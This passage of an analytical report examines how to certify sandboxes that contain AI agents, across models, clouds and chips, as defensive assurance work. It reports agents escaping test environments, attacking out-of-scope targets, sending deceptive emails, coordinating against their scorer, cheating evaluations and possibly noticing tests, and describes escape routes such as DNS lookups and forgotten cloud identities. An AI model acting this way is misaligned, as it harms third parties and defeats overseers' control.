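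That is useful, but it is much weaker than the containment claim that the supplier wrote earlier. The network layer scores 3.2 whether the list has three addresses or three thousand, and even if the package library on the list passes an agent's requests on to the rest of the internet. A fingerprint has no place to record an assumption like the one OpenAI made about its package service. It also doesn't record which agents attacked the sandbox, how many ran at once, for how long, or how confident anyone is in the result.

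The thresholds also measure whether a type of control is present, not whether it works. Lateral movement, in which an agent reaches systems beyond its intended scope, counts as addressed when compute isolation and the network both score 2 or more. The guide gives an ordinary container a 2. Coder's chief executive tentatively gave the network boundary in OpenAI's July tests a 2 as well, though he remarked that it had not held. On his figure, the taxonomy would have marked lateral movement as addressed in the environment from which agents broke into Hugging Face.

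A customer's settings may differ from the ones behind the score. If a product ships with its network filter off, the guide flags the default but bases the fingerprint on what the product can do with the filter on. The environments that Irregular supplied to Anthropic could therefore have had a good fingerprint and still been open to the internet. Coder's chief executive named two further omissions. The guide has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as a kill switch or the automatic replacement of credentials. Its observability score also measures the quality of the logs but not how quickly an alarm reaches a person, which mattered a great deal in July.

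### How far to trust the scores

The taxonomy grades its evidence in four levels, from hands-on testing down to inference from marketing pages. According to TechRadar, nearly all the scores in its own set of 26 products came from documentation, not tests. According to the guide, such a score card is preliminary and no substitute for a security audit. Careful scorers can also rate the same mechanism differently. The guide gives a 2 to a container that relies on Linux namespaces, the kernel feature that provides the container's private view of the machine, while the TechRadar article lists namespaces among the mechanisms that earn a 3.

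For firmer evidence, an operator can run the project's test program inside the sandbox. The program checks what it can reach but doesn't try to break out, because it is designed to do no damage. A score of 4 for compute isolation therefore means only that the program detected a virtual machine, without testing whether that machine withstands attack. The program can also underrate strong designs because it sees them only from the inside. In the invented sandbox, it might mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for no isolation and award 0. It would find no credentials, so it would leave that layer unscored. It would also miss any logs kept outside the agent's reach, which is where NIST and NVIDIA would want them. The guide documents these limitations but still tells users to prefer the program's scores to scores from documentation.

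No single product covers all seven layers well, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher strength at each layer. That rule holds only if the products don't weaken each other, so a combined sandbox needs its own tests, and the guide suggests rerunning the test program inside it.

Every product is scored on the same scale, so the bank can compare its two suppliers, which it cannot do with any official guidance. But this comparison relies on assuming much of what the bank wants proved. The score depends on the type of mechanism, so a small virtual machine scores 4 at both cloud provider A and provider B, whichever model is inside. The portability tags list where a product will run, but they are not evidence that it contains a model equally well in each place.

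### NVIDIA's four workload profiles

NVIDIA starts from the work an agent does and lists the controls it needs. It defines four profiles based on how much authority the agent has, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to behave like an adversary.

An isolated agent writes code with disposable data before anything goes live. It has no production credentials and a restricted network, and the operator records its sessions. A connected agent also works before release but uses approved services, so it gets a short-lived identity, masked data, activity rate and spending limits, and full logging. A production agent changes live systems or data. It has only the access its current task requires, it is subject to independent checks, and a person approves high-impact actions. The adversarial profile is for frontier models, models without guardrails and agents that act as attackers. Its environment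 blocks communication by default, quarantines agents automatically and uses the strongest isolation.

The bank's coding agents would fit the connected profile while they only propose changes, and the production profile if they could deploy them. The three test programmes that went wrong in the summer all fit the adversarial profile. A review against that profile could have caught the problem with AISI's programme before it began, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and the profile calls for blocking it by default.

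The profiles, however, set requirements without saying how to measure them. A supplier could call almost any network "restricted", and NVIDIA doesn't define "strongest isolation". All four profiles also require the system to move to a safer state, approved beforehand by the operator, if a control is missing or out of date. This would be easier to test, because a laboratory could remove a control and check whether the system responds as required. But NVIDIA provides no procedure for such a test, and the operator chooses its own profile and judges whether it complies. NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, so it has an interest in where buyers expect security controls to be placed.

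A profile could use the taxonomy's scores to set a minimum strength for each layer. For example, "restricted network" might mean a score of at least 3.2. NVIDIA doesn't tie its profiles to these scores, and someone would still have to write a test to base the scores on.

### Lists of threats, autonomy levels and weight security

Coder's chief executive also looked in better-known frameworks for a way to grade a sandbox and did not find one. His survey is short and he isn't a neutral judge, but he describes real differences in purpose. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a top-ten list of risks for agents and a security cheat sheet. Both describe threats and remedies at a high level, so a supplier can use them as checklists but cannot derive a comparable score from them.

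The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has several overlapping frameworks, including MAESTRO and an AI Controls Matrix. Its Agentic Trust Framework ranks agents on four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal", by how much they may do without a person. The level could help a supplier state an agent's authority in a containment claim, but it does not indicate how strong the boundary around the agent is.

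RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, but a high level is no evidence of containment.

### Formal standards work

Material like this usually becomes a formal standard through bodies such as ISO and IEC, which work internationally, and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, which work in Europe. Certification to such a standard helps the bank only if the standard covers the sandbox itself. The taxonomy's guide gives no credit at any layer for ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, because such certificates cover an organisation's own controls and not the mechanism that contains an agent.

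In the United States, NIST's consortium has a Task Group 8 on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk described a NIST plan to convene such a group, but ExecutiveGov reported that the group's members had commented on the October practices, so it presumably already exists. NIST also intends to update its federal cybersecurity guidance and write new recommendations on agents, monitoring and supply chains. Those plans followed a May workshop where more than 400 participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, which would help laboratories compare failures even before they agree on a test.

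In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. AISI already works with NIST's AI centre, so the British and US governments have a channel through which they could agree on a test method.

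For now, only the taxonomy gives a buyer scores to compare, and a supplier can publish such scores without anyone having checked them.

| Scheme | What it covers | Test method | Pass mark | Who checks | Comparable across stacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten practices of NIST and its partners | Incidents in training and evaluation | Attack controls before use; replay an incident before restarting | None; senior leaders accept the risk | The operator, with outside auditors advised | No |
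| *Securing AI testing environments* | High-risk cyber tests; excludes production | Shutdown tests | None in the key actions | The organisation's own leaders | No |
| Rebuilt environment of the AI Security Institute | One institute's evaluations | None offered to others | Three promised changes made | AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre | No |
| *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* | Seven layers of any agent sandbox | Scoring guide and a test program | Minimum scores by threat and by use | Whoever does the scoring | Yes on paper, because scores follow the type of mechanism |
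| Four profiles of NVIDIA | Controls for four kinds of agent work | None | Required controls, without measurements | The operator | No |
| OWASP, Cloud Security Alliance and RAND | Threats, controls and autonomy, and theft of weights | None for a whole sandbox | None for a whole sandbox | Nobody, for sandboxes | No |

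## Whether containment proved for one model holds for the next

The bank's first supplier ran its 300 tests with model M. When M's developer releases a stronger model, the supplier will want to switch to it without repeating the tests, and the bank will want to know whether the old results apply to the new model.

NVIDIA's post of August 2026 makes the strongest case that they do. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

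1. The controls sit outside the model, in the runtime and the layers beneath it, where an agent can neither change them nor decline to use them.
2. Given the same approved policy and the same verified state, these controls reach the same decision every time.
3. Every action that changes anything outside the boundary has to pass through them.
4. The guarantee therefore holds whichever model runs above.

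For some controls, containment proved for one model plainly holds for the next. If the repository token is never inside the sandbox, no agent can read it there, however capable it is. NVIDIA tells operators to treat everything above the boundary as possibly mistaken, compromised or adversarial, so its approach doesn't rely on good behaviour either.

The UK institute's July incident is not a counterexample either. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but the agents had live internet access. Only their instructions limited what they could attack, the arrangement NVIDIA warns against.

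NVIDIA asks suppliers to state their assumptions and concedes that a policy can be wrong, that enforcement is "not infallible" and that outcomes outside the system can remain uncertain. These concessions considerably weaken the last step of the argument, because a more capable model may succeed where enforcement can fail or an assumption is false.

### Fixed rules in imperfect software

A gateway that permits three addresses applies the same rule to every agent, but its software may have a flaw that lets through an unusual request its programmers never considered. The gateway would allow that request every time. A weaker model might never send it, in which case the supplier's test record would show no failures until a stronger model sent it.

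AISI has come close to directly testing whether containment proved for one model holds for the next. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. Three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, each had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A certifier who had tested the network only with Sol would have found nothing wrong with it.

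Zero Energy is an office network, though, and an agent sandbox usually exposes much less to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. No security team was watching, a Windows feature that protects credentials was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. That fault makes the result weaker evidence about well-configured networks. It also illustrates the gap in NVIDIA's argument, because the design called for a separation that the router did not enforce.

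Tests on real software show a similar jump. Irregular gives models security objectives against current commercial products, again without planting a flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, puts the success rate on easy challenges at 14 per cent for Sol and 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones at 15 and 30 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while being tested on known ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A supplier therefore can't assume that a new model will miss the flaws that earlier models missed.

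### Effects that pass through services and people

Showing that every effect crosses an enforcement point is hard. NVIDIA's design rules call for operators to check every effect, but its minimum requirements cover only effects that are in scope and high-impact, so someone has to decide in advance which effects qualify. A comment on a software project, for example, would probably look harmless.

Checking every request at a gateway doesn't reveal everything a permitted service will do with it. In OpenAI's July tests, the package service was permitted as a source of packages, but it turned out to be able to reach the whole internet. The chief executive of Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for agents, describes a related weakness in SC Media. His researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox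 that interacted with the restricted agent. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For the bank, that might include the server that later builds and runs the code its agents write.

Agents can also affect things outside their containment by influencing people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in AISI's July incident, the agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A gateway could have inspected each message and found nothing on its forbidden list, but a person outside the boundary could still have believed the message and caused damage by acting on it.

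The bank has a milder form of the same problem. Its agents cannot approve their own changes, so an employee does. The strength of that control depends partly on how convincing the agent is, because a more persuasive model will get more approvals. NVIDIA's production profile relies on the same control. The same request also doesn't always get the same decision, since a tired reviewer may accept what he would otherwise have rejected.

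### The comparison of Astra and Sol

A new model may also try to cross a boundary more often than the old one did. AISI tested for this before GPT-6 Astra's public release by giving the model a cybersecurity evaluation to complete, and published the results on 28 September. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a tool called Petri used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so no action reached a real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity so it could see what the model would attempt.

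Astra completed a supply-chain attack on simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others will use. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, never completed one, though it was run on a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

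The wording of the task made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that triggered the behaviour most, AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a proportionally bigger change than the one between Sol and Astra, although the two comparisons use different sets of scenarios. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as a yes even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

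These results measure propensity, meaning how often a model attempts something under given conditions. The test had no boundary, such as a gateway or hypervisor, for Astra to defeat, and language models simulated everything it attacked, so the results provide no evidence about whether any boundary holds, and the 29.2 per cent is not an escape rate. If the behaviour carried over to real work, an operator who replaced Sol with Astra could expect more than four times as many such attempts, but a boundary that stopped all of them would be just as sound as before.

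Containment proved for one model may not hold for the next. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it. OpenAI also got the opposite ranking from its own test, which it built after the Hugging Face incident to see whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, though its system card, the safety document published with the model, describes them.

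The two results can both be right, since the tasks differ. An earlier AISI study of cheating in cyber evaluations, which measured much the same tendency, produced a third result, with almost no difference between the models. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 11.4 per cent of runs and Sol in 12.6 per cent, The Decoder reported. No single figure captures how likely a model is to test its limits, so a certifier shouldn't accept weaker evidence for a sandbox just because the model inside it did well on one such test.

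### What changes a result when the boundary stays the same

Even with one model and one sandbox, two laboratories can get different results because they set up the attack differently.

The harness affects what an agent can do as well as what it tries. NVIDIA credits a technique called Agentic Variation Operators with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and presents the technique as evidence that the harness matters. Help Net Security reports that AISI also said a better harness could have improved the models' results on Zero Energy. A sandbox that withstands a model in a simple harness may not withstand the same model in a better one, and the supplier may not control which harness its customers use next year.

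The budget is the amount of computing an agent may use before the laboratory stops it, usually counted in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security reports that the median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the faster model typically needed about 73 million tokens. The bank's supplier stopped each of its tests after 24 hours. Under that limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy would have been counted as failures to break in. AISI has found more generally that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

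Agents that cooperate can succeed where the same number working separately would fail. Suppose escaping a sandbox takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making all three. Among 20 agents that cannot communicate, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 per cent. If the 20 can share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group's chance of making all three rises to about 68 per cent. Real discoveries are not independent, but the example shows why a test with isolated agents is poor evidence about agents that can leave each other messages. Cooperating agents may also choose new targets. A METR researcher told Axios that in July OpenAI's agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers they wanted, and turned to the system that would score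 them.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real companies as part of an exercise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a test environment whose records the tested models could not reliably tell from those of real deployment, but it still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. A containment laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by ordering the agent to attack, since it then doesn't have to guess whether the agent would attack without being told to, but it still can't be sure that the agent is trying its hardest.

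### Certifying each model

Under the most cautious rule, a certificate applies only to the model named in it, and each new model needs new tests. The Pillar Security commentary in SC Media recommends a similar approach, repeating relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions materially change. A buyer gets the most direct evidence from tests of the model that will run in the sandbox.

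Testing each new model is also expensive and slow. For a company with two harnesses, three clouds and two kinds of processor, each new model adds 12 combinations to test. AISI published its simulation results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about nine weeks later. The British assessment of FIOR's gateway took nearly six months. At that pace, a certificate would often arrive after the supplier had moved on to another model.

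The rule can also give false assurance, because the same model can be run with a different harness, budget or number of agents. A certificate for M, tested in one harness with a small budget, may be less useful to the bank than a certificate for a stronger model that attacked the same sandbox for a week.

### Certifying a capability band

A certifier could instead sort models into bands by ability and let a certificate cover every model up to a stated band. Each new model would need testing only once, and every operator could reuse the result. Developers already use bands to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own framework.

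"Cannot rule out" is an awkward result for a certifier, who would have to treat the model as being in the higher band. Capability tests, by contrast, tend to underestimate a model, because they show what it managed and not the most it could manage. AISI says this of its Zero Energy results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had also expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network, so even specialists can misjudge when models will reach the next band.

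Models' abilities also improve unevenly. Between Sol and Astra, the success rate more than quadrupled on Irregular's easy challenges but only doubled on the medium ones, so whether the two models shared a band would depend largely on the choice of challenges. A band based on hacking skill would also miss an agent that was unusually good at persuading reviewers. Bands for containment would need tests of the relevant skills, and one could be AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers.

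Certificates for low bands may also become outdated quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, citing AISI, says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier. He expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. A bank that avoided the newest commercial models would still reach the next band a few months later.

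### Certifying against a worst-case agent

The third rule follows from NVIDIA's own instruction to treat everything above the boundary as potentially adversarial. Whichever model the supplier uses, the certifier assumes an agent that controls everything inside the sandbox, has information about how the controls work, cooperates with every other agent and tries to escape. If the boundary holds against that agent, it also holds against weaker ones, so changing the model requires no new tests.

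For the supplier, the main drawback of assuming a worst-case agent is lost usefulness. Such an agent would exploit any service that allowed more access than its listing suggested, so the supplier would have to block the service or replace it with a much simpler one. The agent would also persuade a reviewer to approve anything, so human approval would no longer be a sufficient control on its own. Many ordinary coding agents would fail certification even though they were unlikely to do any harm.

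The larger difficulty is that nobody can run a worst-case agent. A laboratory can reason about one, which works well when a control depends on something being absent. No model can directly read a token that isn't in the sandbox, or open a network connection from a machine with no network device. Reasoning works badly when a control depends on nobody finding a flaw in a gateway or hypervisor. The laboratory then has to attack the control with the best people and models it has, and the result again depends on how good those attackers are. A certificate based on such tests can't guarantee protection against agents that don't exist yet.

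The most defensible rule combines the last two. A supplier would write its claim against a worst-case agent, and the certifier would accept it for any model wherever the control works by absence. For all other controls, the certificate would state the capability band of the strongest attacker the laboratory used, along with its harness, budget and numbers. The bank could then replace M with any model in that band or below. Some risk would remain, because a model with lower overall scores can occasionally find a route that a stronger one missed. But if the bank wanted a model from the band above, it would know which protections to retest.

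## Whether containment carries over between clouds and chips

The bank's first supplier wrote its claim for x86 virtual machines at cloud provider A. Suppose the supplier wants to run the same agents at provider B, which is cheaper, and later to use machines with a different accelerator. The model, harness and runtime would stay the same, but the layers beneath them, none of which the supplier wrote, would change.

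### How cloud providers isolate workloads

A virtual machine's isolation is only as strong as its hypervisor, and the three largest providers use different ones. Microsoft Azure uses Microsoft's Hyper-V. Google Cloud uses a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a much smaller hypervisor derived from KVM. A flaw in one may not exist in another. If the supplier's agents failed to escape from A's virtual machines in 300 runs, the result is direct evidence about A's hypervisor but only weak evidence about B's.

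Many services run agents in something other than an ordinary virtual machine. AWS built Firecracker, open-source software for micro virtual machines, to run very large numbers of short jobs. Firecracker imitates only a handful of simple devices, whereas a general-purpose virtual machine imitates most of a computer's parts, so an agent has less code to attack. A Firecracker machine can start in about an eighth of a second, which lets an operator give each agent session its own kernel and discard it afterwards. Kata Containers, an open-source project, offers something similar to operators who already work with containers. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) describes Kata Containers as lightweight virtual machines that behave like containers but isolate workloads more strongly.

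Google's gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the agent's code asks the operating system to open a file, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it, and it makes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel underneath. A laboratory attacking gVisor looks mainly for mistakes in its imitation of Linux. A laboratory attacking Firecracker looks for mistakes in its few devices or in KVM, so a clean result for one design reveals little about the other. (Google calls gVisor's central component Sentry. It has no connection with NVIDIA's watchdog of the same name.)

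AWS also moves part of the boundary off the main processor. Each server has Nitro cards that handle networking and storage, and the customer's traffic has to pass through a card to enter or leave. An agent that took over the server's main processor still wouldn't control the card. AWS even rents out servers with no hypervisor, because the cards can enforce the network rules without one. Azure and Google have their own hardware for similar work, but customers generally can't install their own software on it.

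Attaching an accelerator can change the design again. Firecracker has long left out support for attached accelerators, so a supplier whose agents need one may have to use a larger virtual machine. gVisor can let an agent use an NVIDIA accelerator by passing a filtered set of requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, but this exposes the driver to attack by the agent. A supplier could therefore change its isolation mechanism several times without changing the words "x86 virtual machines" in its claim. The supplier should name the isolation software and its version in the claim, and state whether an accelerator is attached.

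### One network policy on three clouds

The supplier's policy number 17 allows three destinations: the model, the code repository and the package library. To apply it at another provider, the supplier has to translate it into that provider's settings for accounts, routes and firewalls. Any setting the supplier forgets takes the provider's default, and defaults differ between providers, according to their documentation.

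| Default for a new virtual machine | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None until the customer attaches a role | A default service account, if the customer uses the standard tools | None until the customer enables one |
| Outbound firewall rule | Allows everything | Allows everything | Allows traffic to the internet |
| Route to the internet | Present in the default network, absent from a newly built one | Present, but the machine also needs an external address or a gateway | Long present even without a public address; Microsoft has been withdrawing it from new networks |
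| Records of network traffic | Off | Off; a sample when switched on | Off |

Identity is the easiest of these to overlook. A cloud machine can have an identity, and any program running on it can usually request a short-lived credential in that identity's name. If the supplier built its sandbox at AWS and never attached a role, an agent had no credential to find. The same setup script, adapted for Google Cloud, could create machines that run under a default account. Google used to give that account broad rights over the customer's whole project, but stopped doing so for organisations created since May 2024. Two customers with the same settings file could therefore end up with different boundaries because one created its organisation earlier.

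The firewall rules also don't carry over exactly. The basic AWS firewall accepts ranges of numeric addresses but not website names. A package library often shares its numeric addresses with many other sites, so a rule that allows the library may allow them as well. To permit the library by name, the supplier needs an additional firewall product or its own gateway. At all three providers, the ordinary rules also don't block the provider's own name-lookup service, which converts a website's name into a numeric address. Each lookup sends a small message out of the sandbox. The supplier promised that its agents cannot exchange data with anything else, directly or through another system, so the laboratory has to test lookups separately at each provider.

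The difference may not show up in the logs. By default, all three providers record administrative actions, such as creating a machine, but they generally don't record each time a stored file is read. An agent that used a forgotten identity to read customer records might therefore leave no trace at any of them. AWS's traffic records omit lookups sent to its own service, even after the customer has switched the records on. If the supplier reported "no forbidden connections logged" at both providers, the bank would need to know what each one was logging.

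A laboratory can find most of these problems cheaply, without an AI model, by starting a machine with the supplier's settings and checking what it can reach against policy 17. It can repeat the check at every provider and after every change.

### Who is responsible for the boundary

Cloud providers publish a division of security duties that they call shared responsibility. In AWS's version, the provider secures the buildings, hardware and hypervisor (security "of" the cloud), and the customer secures its own data, identities and settings (security "in" the cloud). The provider is therefore responsible if an agent breaks out of a virtual machine through a flaw in the hypervisor, while the supplier, as the customer, is responsible if the agent leaves through a route the supplier forgot to close.

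The division of responsibility between customer and cloud provider depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, whereas the provider does this for a managed service that runs the customer's code. The supplier might therefore take on new duties when it moves from A to B, even though its agents do the same work. NVIDIA (2026) includes laboratories, enterprises and hardware providers in the shared responsibility model for its agent platform. The bank's arrangement has at least five parties: the bank, the supplier, the model's developer, the cloud provider and the chip maker. A containment claim has to assign every control to one of them, because otherwise each can reasonably assume that another is checking it.

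### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP establish

When the bank asks about provider B, the supplier will probably send B's existing assurance reports. These are useful because the bank can't inspect a data centre itself, but none of them covers tests of the boundary around an agent.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls that a service organisation describes, judged against criteria from the American accounting profession. Security is always in scope, and the organisation can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The organisation writes the description and chooses its own controls, so two organisations can both receive clean reports with quite different controls.

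The useful part of the cloud provider's SOC 2 report for the bank is the list, usually near the back, of controls that customers must operate for the provider's own controls to be sufficient. These would typically include restricting outbound traffic. The supplier may also have a SOC 2 report, but such reports often exclude the cloud provider's controls and refer to the provider's report instead. The bank could then hold two clean reports, even though the provider's report leaves network policy to the customer and the supplier's has no mention of agents.

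ISO 27001 certification covers a management system. An accredited body checks that the organisation assesses its security risks, chooses controls to treat them, documents any it leaves out and reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. It gives the bank reason to think someone at provider B is in charge of fixing hypervisor flaws, but the auditor doesn't attack the hypervisor.

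FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, comes closest to a containment test. It has traditionally used fixed lists of controls from NIST's catalogue, with more than 300 at the moderate level, and independent assessors test them. Its guidance on penetration testing includes attacks by one customer on another and on the provider's management systems. This gives the bank evidence that an agent which controlled its whole virtual machine would struggle to reach the provider or other customers.

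But the assessors test the provider's system up to a defined authorisation boundary, and the agent's sandbox is a customer's configuration inside it. FedRAMP would normally allow a route from that sandbox to the open internet, because customers are entitled to use the internet. The assessment also covers only a named service, so approval of a provider's virtual machines doesn't automatically extend to a new service for running agents.

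### One supplier behind several laboratories

Reports on separate organisations can also give a buyer too much confidence if those organisations depend on the same supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI have different models and security teams, yet both relied on test environments from Irregular that were wrongly open to the internet. SC Media reports that in OpenAI's case, the name of a fictional target also matched a real website.

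Suppose three laboratories each have a one-in-20 chance of testing in a misconfigured environment. If they build their environments separately, the chance that all three are misconfigured is one in 8,000. If they buy the same environment from the same firm, the chance is one in 20. Engineers call such a shared fault a common cause of failure. A regulator who saw three clean results from the shared environment might count them as three pieces of evidence about isolation when they amount to one.

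Irregular says its customers' disclosures came from one issue in one scenario. If so, repeating the test with another model would not have exposed the fault, and neither would moving the same scenario and settings to another cloud. Irregular has since described further work on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating environments.

The SC Media commentary proposes changing contracts so that an evaluator would have to notify every customer whose runs passed through a faulty configuration, even if it discovered the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also require the evaluator to check their past runs for the fault and report the result. For this to work, the evaluator has to record which services customers shared. Containment claims need the same information, including the cloud account, package service and runtime, since any of these could link failures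 at suppliers that look independent.

### How attestation works

A contract can oblige provider B to run version 4.2 of the supplier's workspace, but the bank would still have to take B's word that it did. Attestation is meant to replace that trust with evidence. Its standard vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

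For example, a service at the bank holds the repository token and releases it only to a machine running the approved runtime. The service is the relying party, the rented machine is the attester, and the bank can run the verifier itself or use someone else's. The exchange has four main steps.

1. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. Many designs collect the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the next measurement is m, the new value is H(R ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.
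2. *Signing.* The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs the measurements together with that number, using a key that ordinary software cannot read. The random number prevents a dishonest host from replaying an old report.
3. *Comparison.* The verifier checks the signature and traces the key to a certificate from the manufacturer. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate, then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce.
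4. *Decision.* The relying party applies its own policy to the result. The bank might accept a machine with slightly old firmware for test data but refuse to give it the repository token.

RFC 9334 keeps the verifier's policy separate from the relying party's, which matters when different firms play the roles. If provider B also runs the verifier, the bank is trusting B to judge B's own machines. The RFC also separates the role of vouching for the hardware, often held by the chip maker, from that of supplying the reference values, often held by the software's publisher. Anyone who can add a false reference value to the list can get the wrong software approved, even though every signature is genuine.

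### One agent on two stacks

Suppose the supplier runs its coding agent in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA accelerator. A confidential virtual machine uses a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and can attest to its state. On an AMD processor, a separate security processor measures the virtual machine's initial memory at launch and signs a report with a key specific to that chip. A chain of certificates links the key to AMD.

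That launch measurement covers the first software loaded, typically the firmware. The firmware then has to measure the kernel, the kernel or a helper program has to measure the runtime, and so on up to network policy 17. If one link in this chain is missing, the report can be valid and still leave out the part the bank cares about. Providers also arrange the chain differently. On many of Azure's confidential machines, a layer of Microsoft's software starts first and supplies a virtual security chip to the customer's system, so the bank can't expect the same AMD processor to produce the same measurements at Azure and at Google.

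The NVIDIA accelerator has to prove its own state. It holds a key that NVIDIA certifies, and it signs measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares these measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes. It also has to confirm that the processor's report and the accelerator's report come from the same machine. Otherwise a dishonest operator could combine good reports from two different machines.

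The alternative is AWS with its own accelerator, Trainium. In 2025 AWS introduced attestation for ordinary virtual machines, including ones with accelerators. When the customer builds a machine image, they also receive its reference values. When the machine runs, AWS's Nitro system signs a document containing the measurements, with a certificate that leads back to AWS. The document has fields for the measurements and the verifier's random number, but none for a separate report signed by the accelerator, so the bank has to rely on AWS's design and management of its servers for assurance about the accelerator.

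| | Confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA accelerator | AWS machine with a Trainium accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the machine | AMD or Intel | AWS |
| Root of trust for the accelerator | NVIDIA | AWS, with no separate signed report |
| Form of the evidence | A report from the processor and another from the accelerator | One document from the Nitro system |
| Source of reference values | Chip makers, the cloud provider and the supplier | AWS's tools, when the customer builds the image |
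| Protection from the provider | The processor encrypts the machine's memory | AWS says its staff have no means of access |

In the first arrangement, the bank needs little trust in the cloud provider, provided it trusts the chip makers. With AWS's own stack, the same company hosts the agent, makes the accelerator and signs the evidence. This isn't necessarily weaker. NCC Group, which assessed FIOR's gateway, also reviewed the Nitro design for AWS in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the claim about staff access. But the bank's supplier excluded the cloud provider's staff from its claim, and a competitor using confidential virtual machines might include them. A certifier who accepted "attested" from both suppliers would be treating two different claims as equal.

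A common format for attestation reports would help only a little, because two reports can have the same layout and still cover different parts of the machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force has already published such a format, the Entity Attestation Token, and NVIDIA's verification service uses it for its results. Before a certifier can compare reports, there has to be agreement on which components every report must cover.

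### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows that a particular kind of chip started particular software. If the supplier has measured the network policy too, the bank also knows that policy 17 was loaded. But if the supplier had approved a policy that mistakenly allowed access to the whole internet, its hash would match and the verifier would accept it. The verifier would also accept a runtime with an unknown flaw, because the flawed version and the approved version are the same file.

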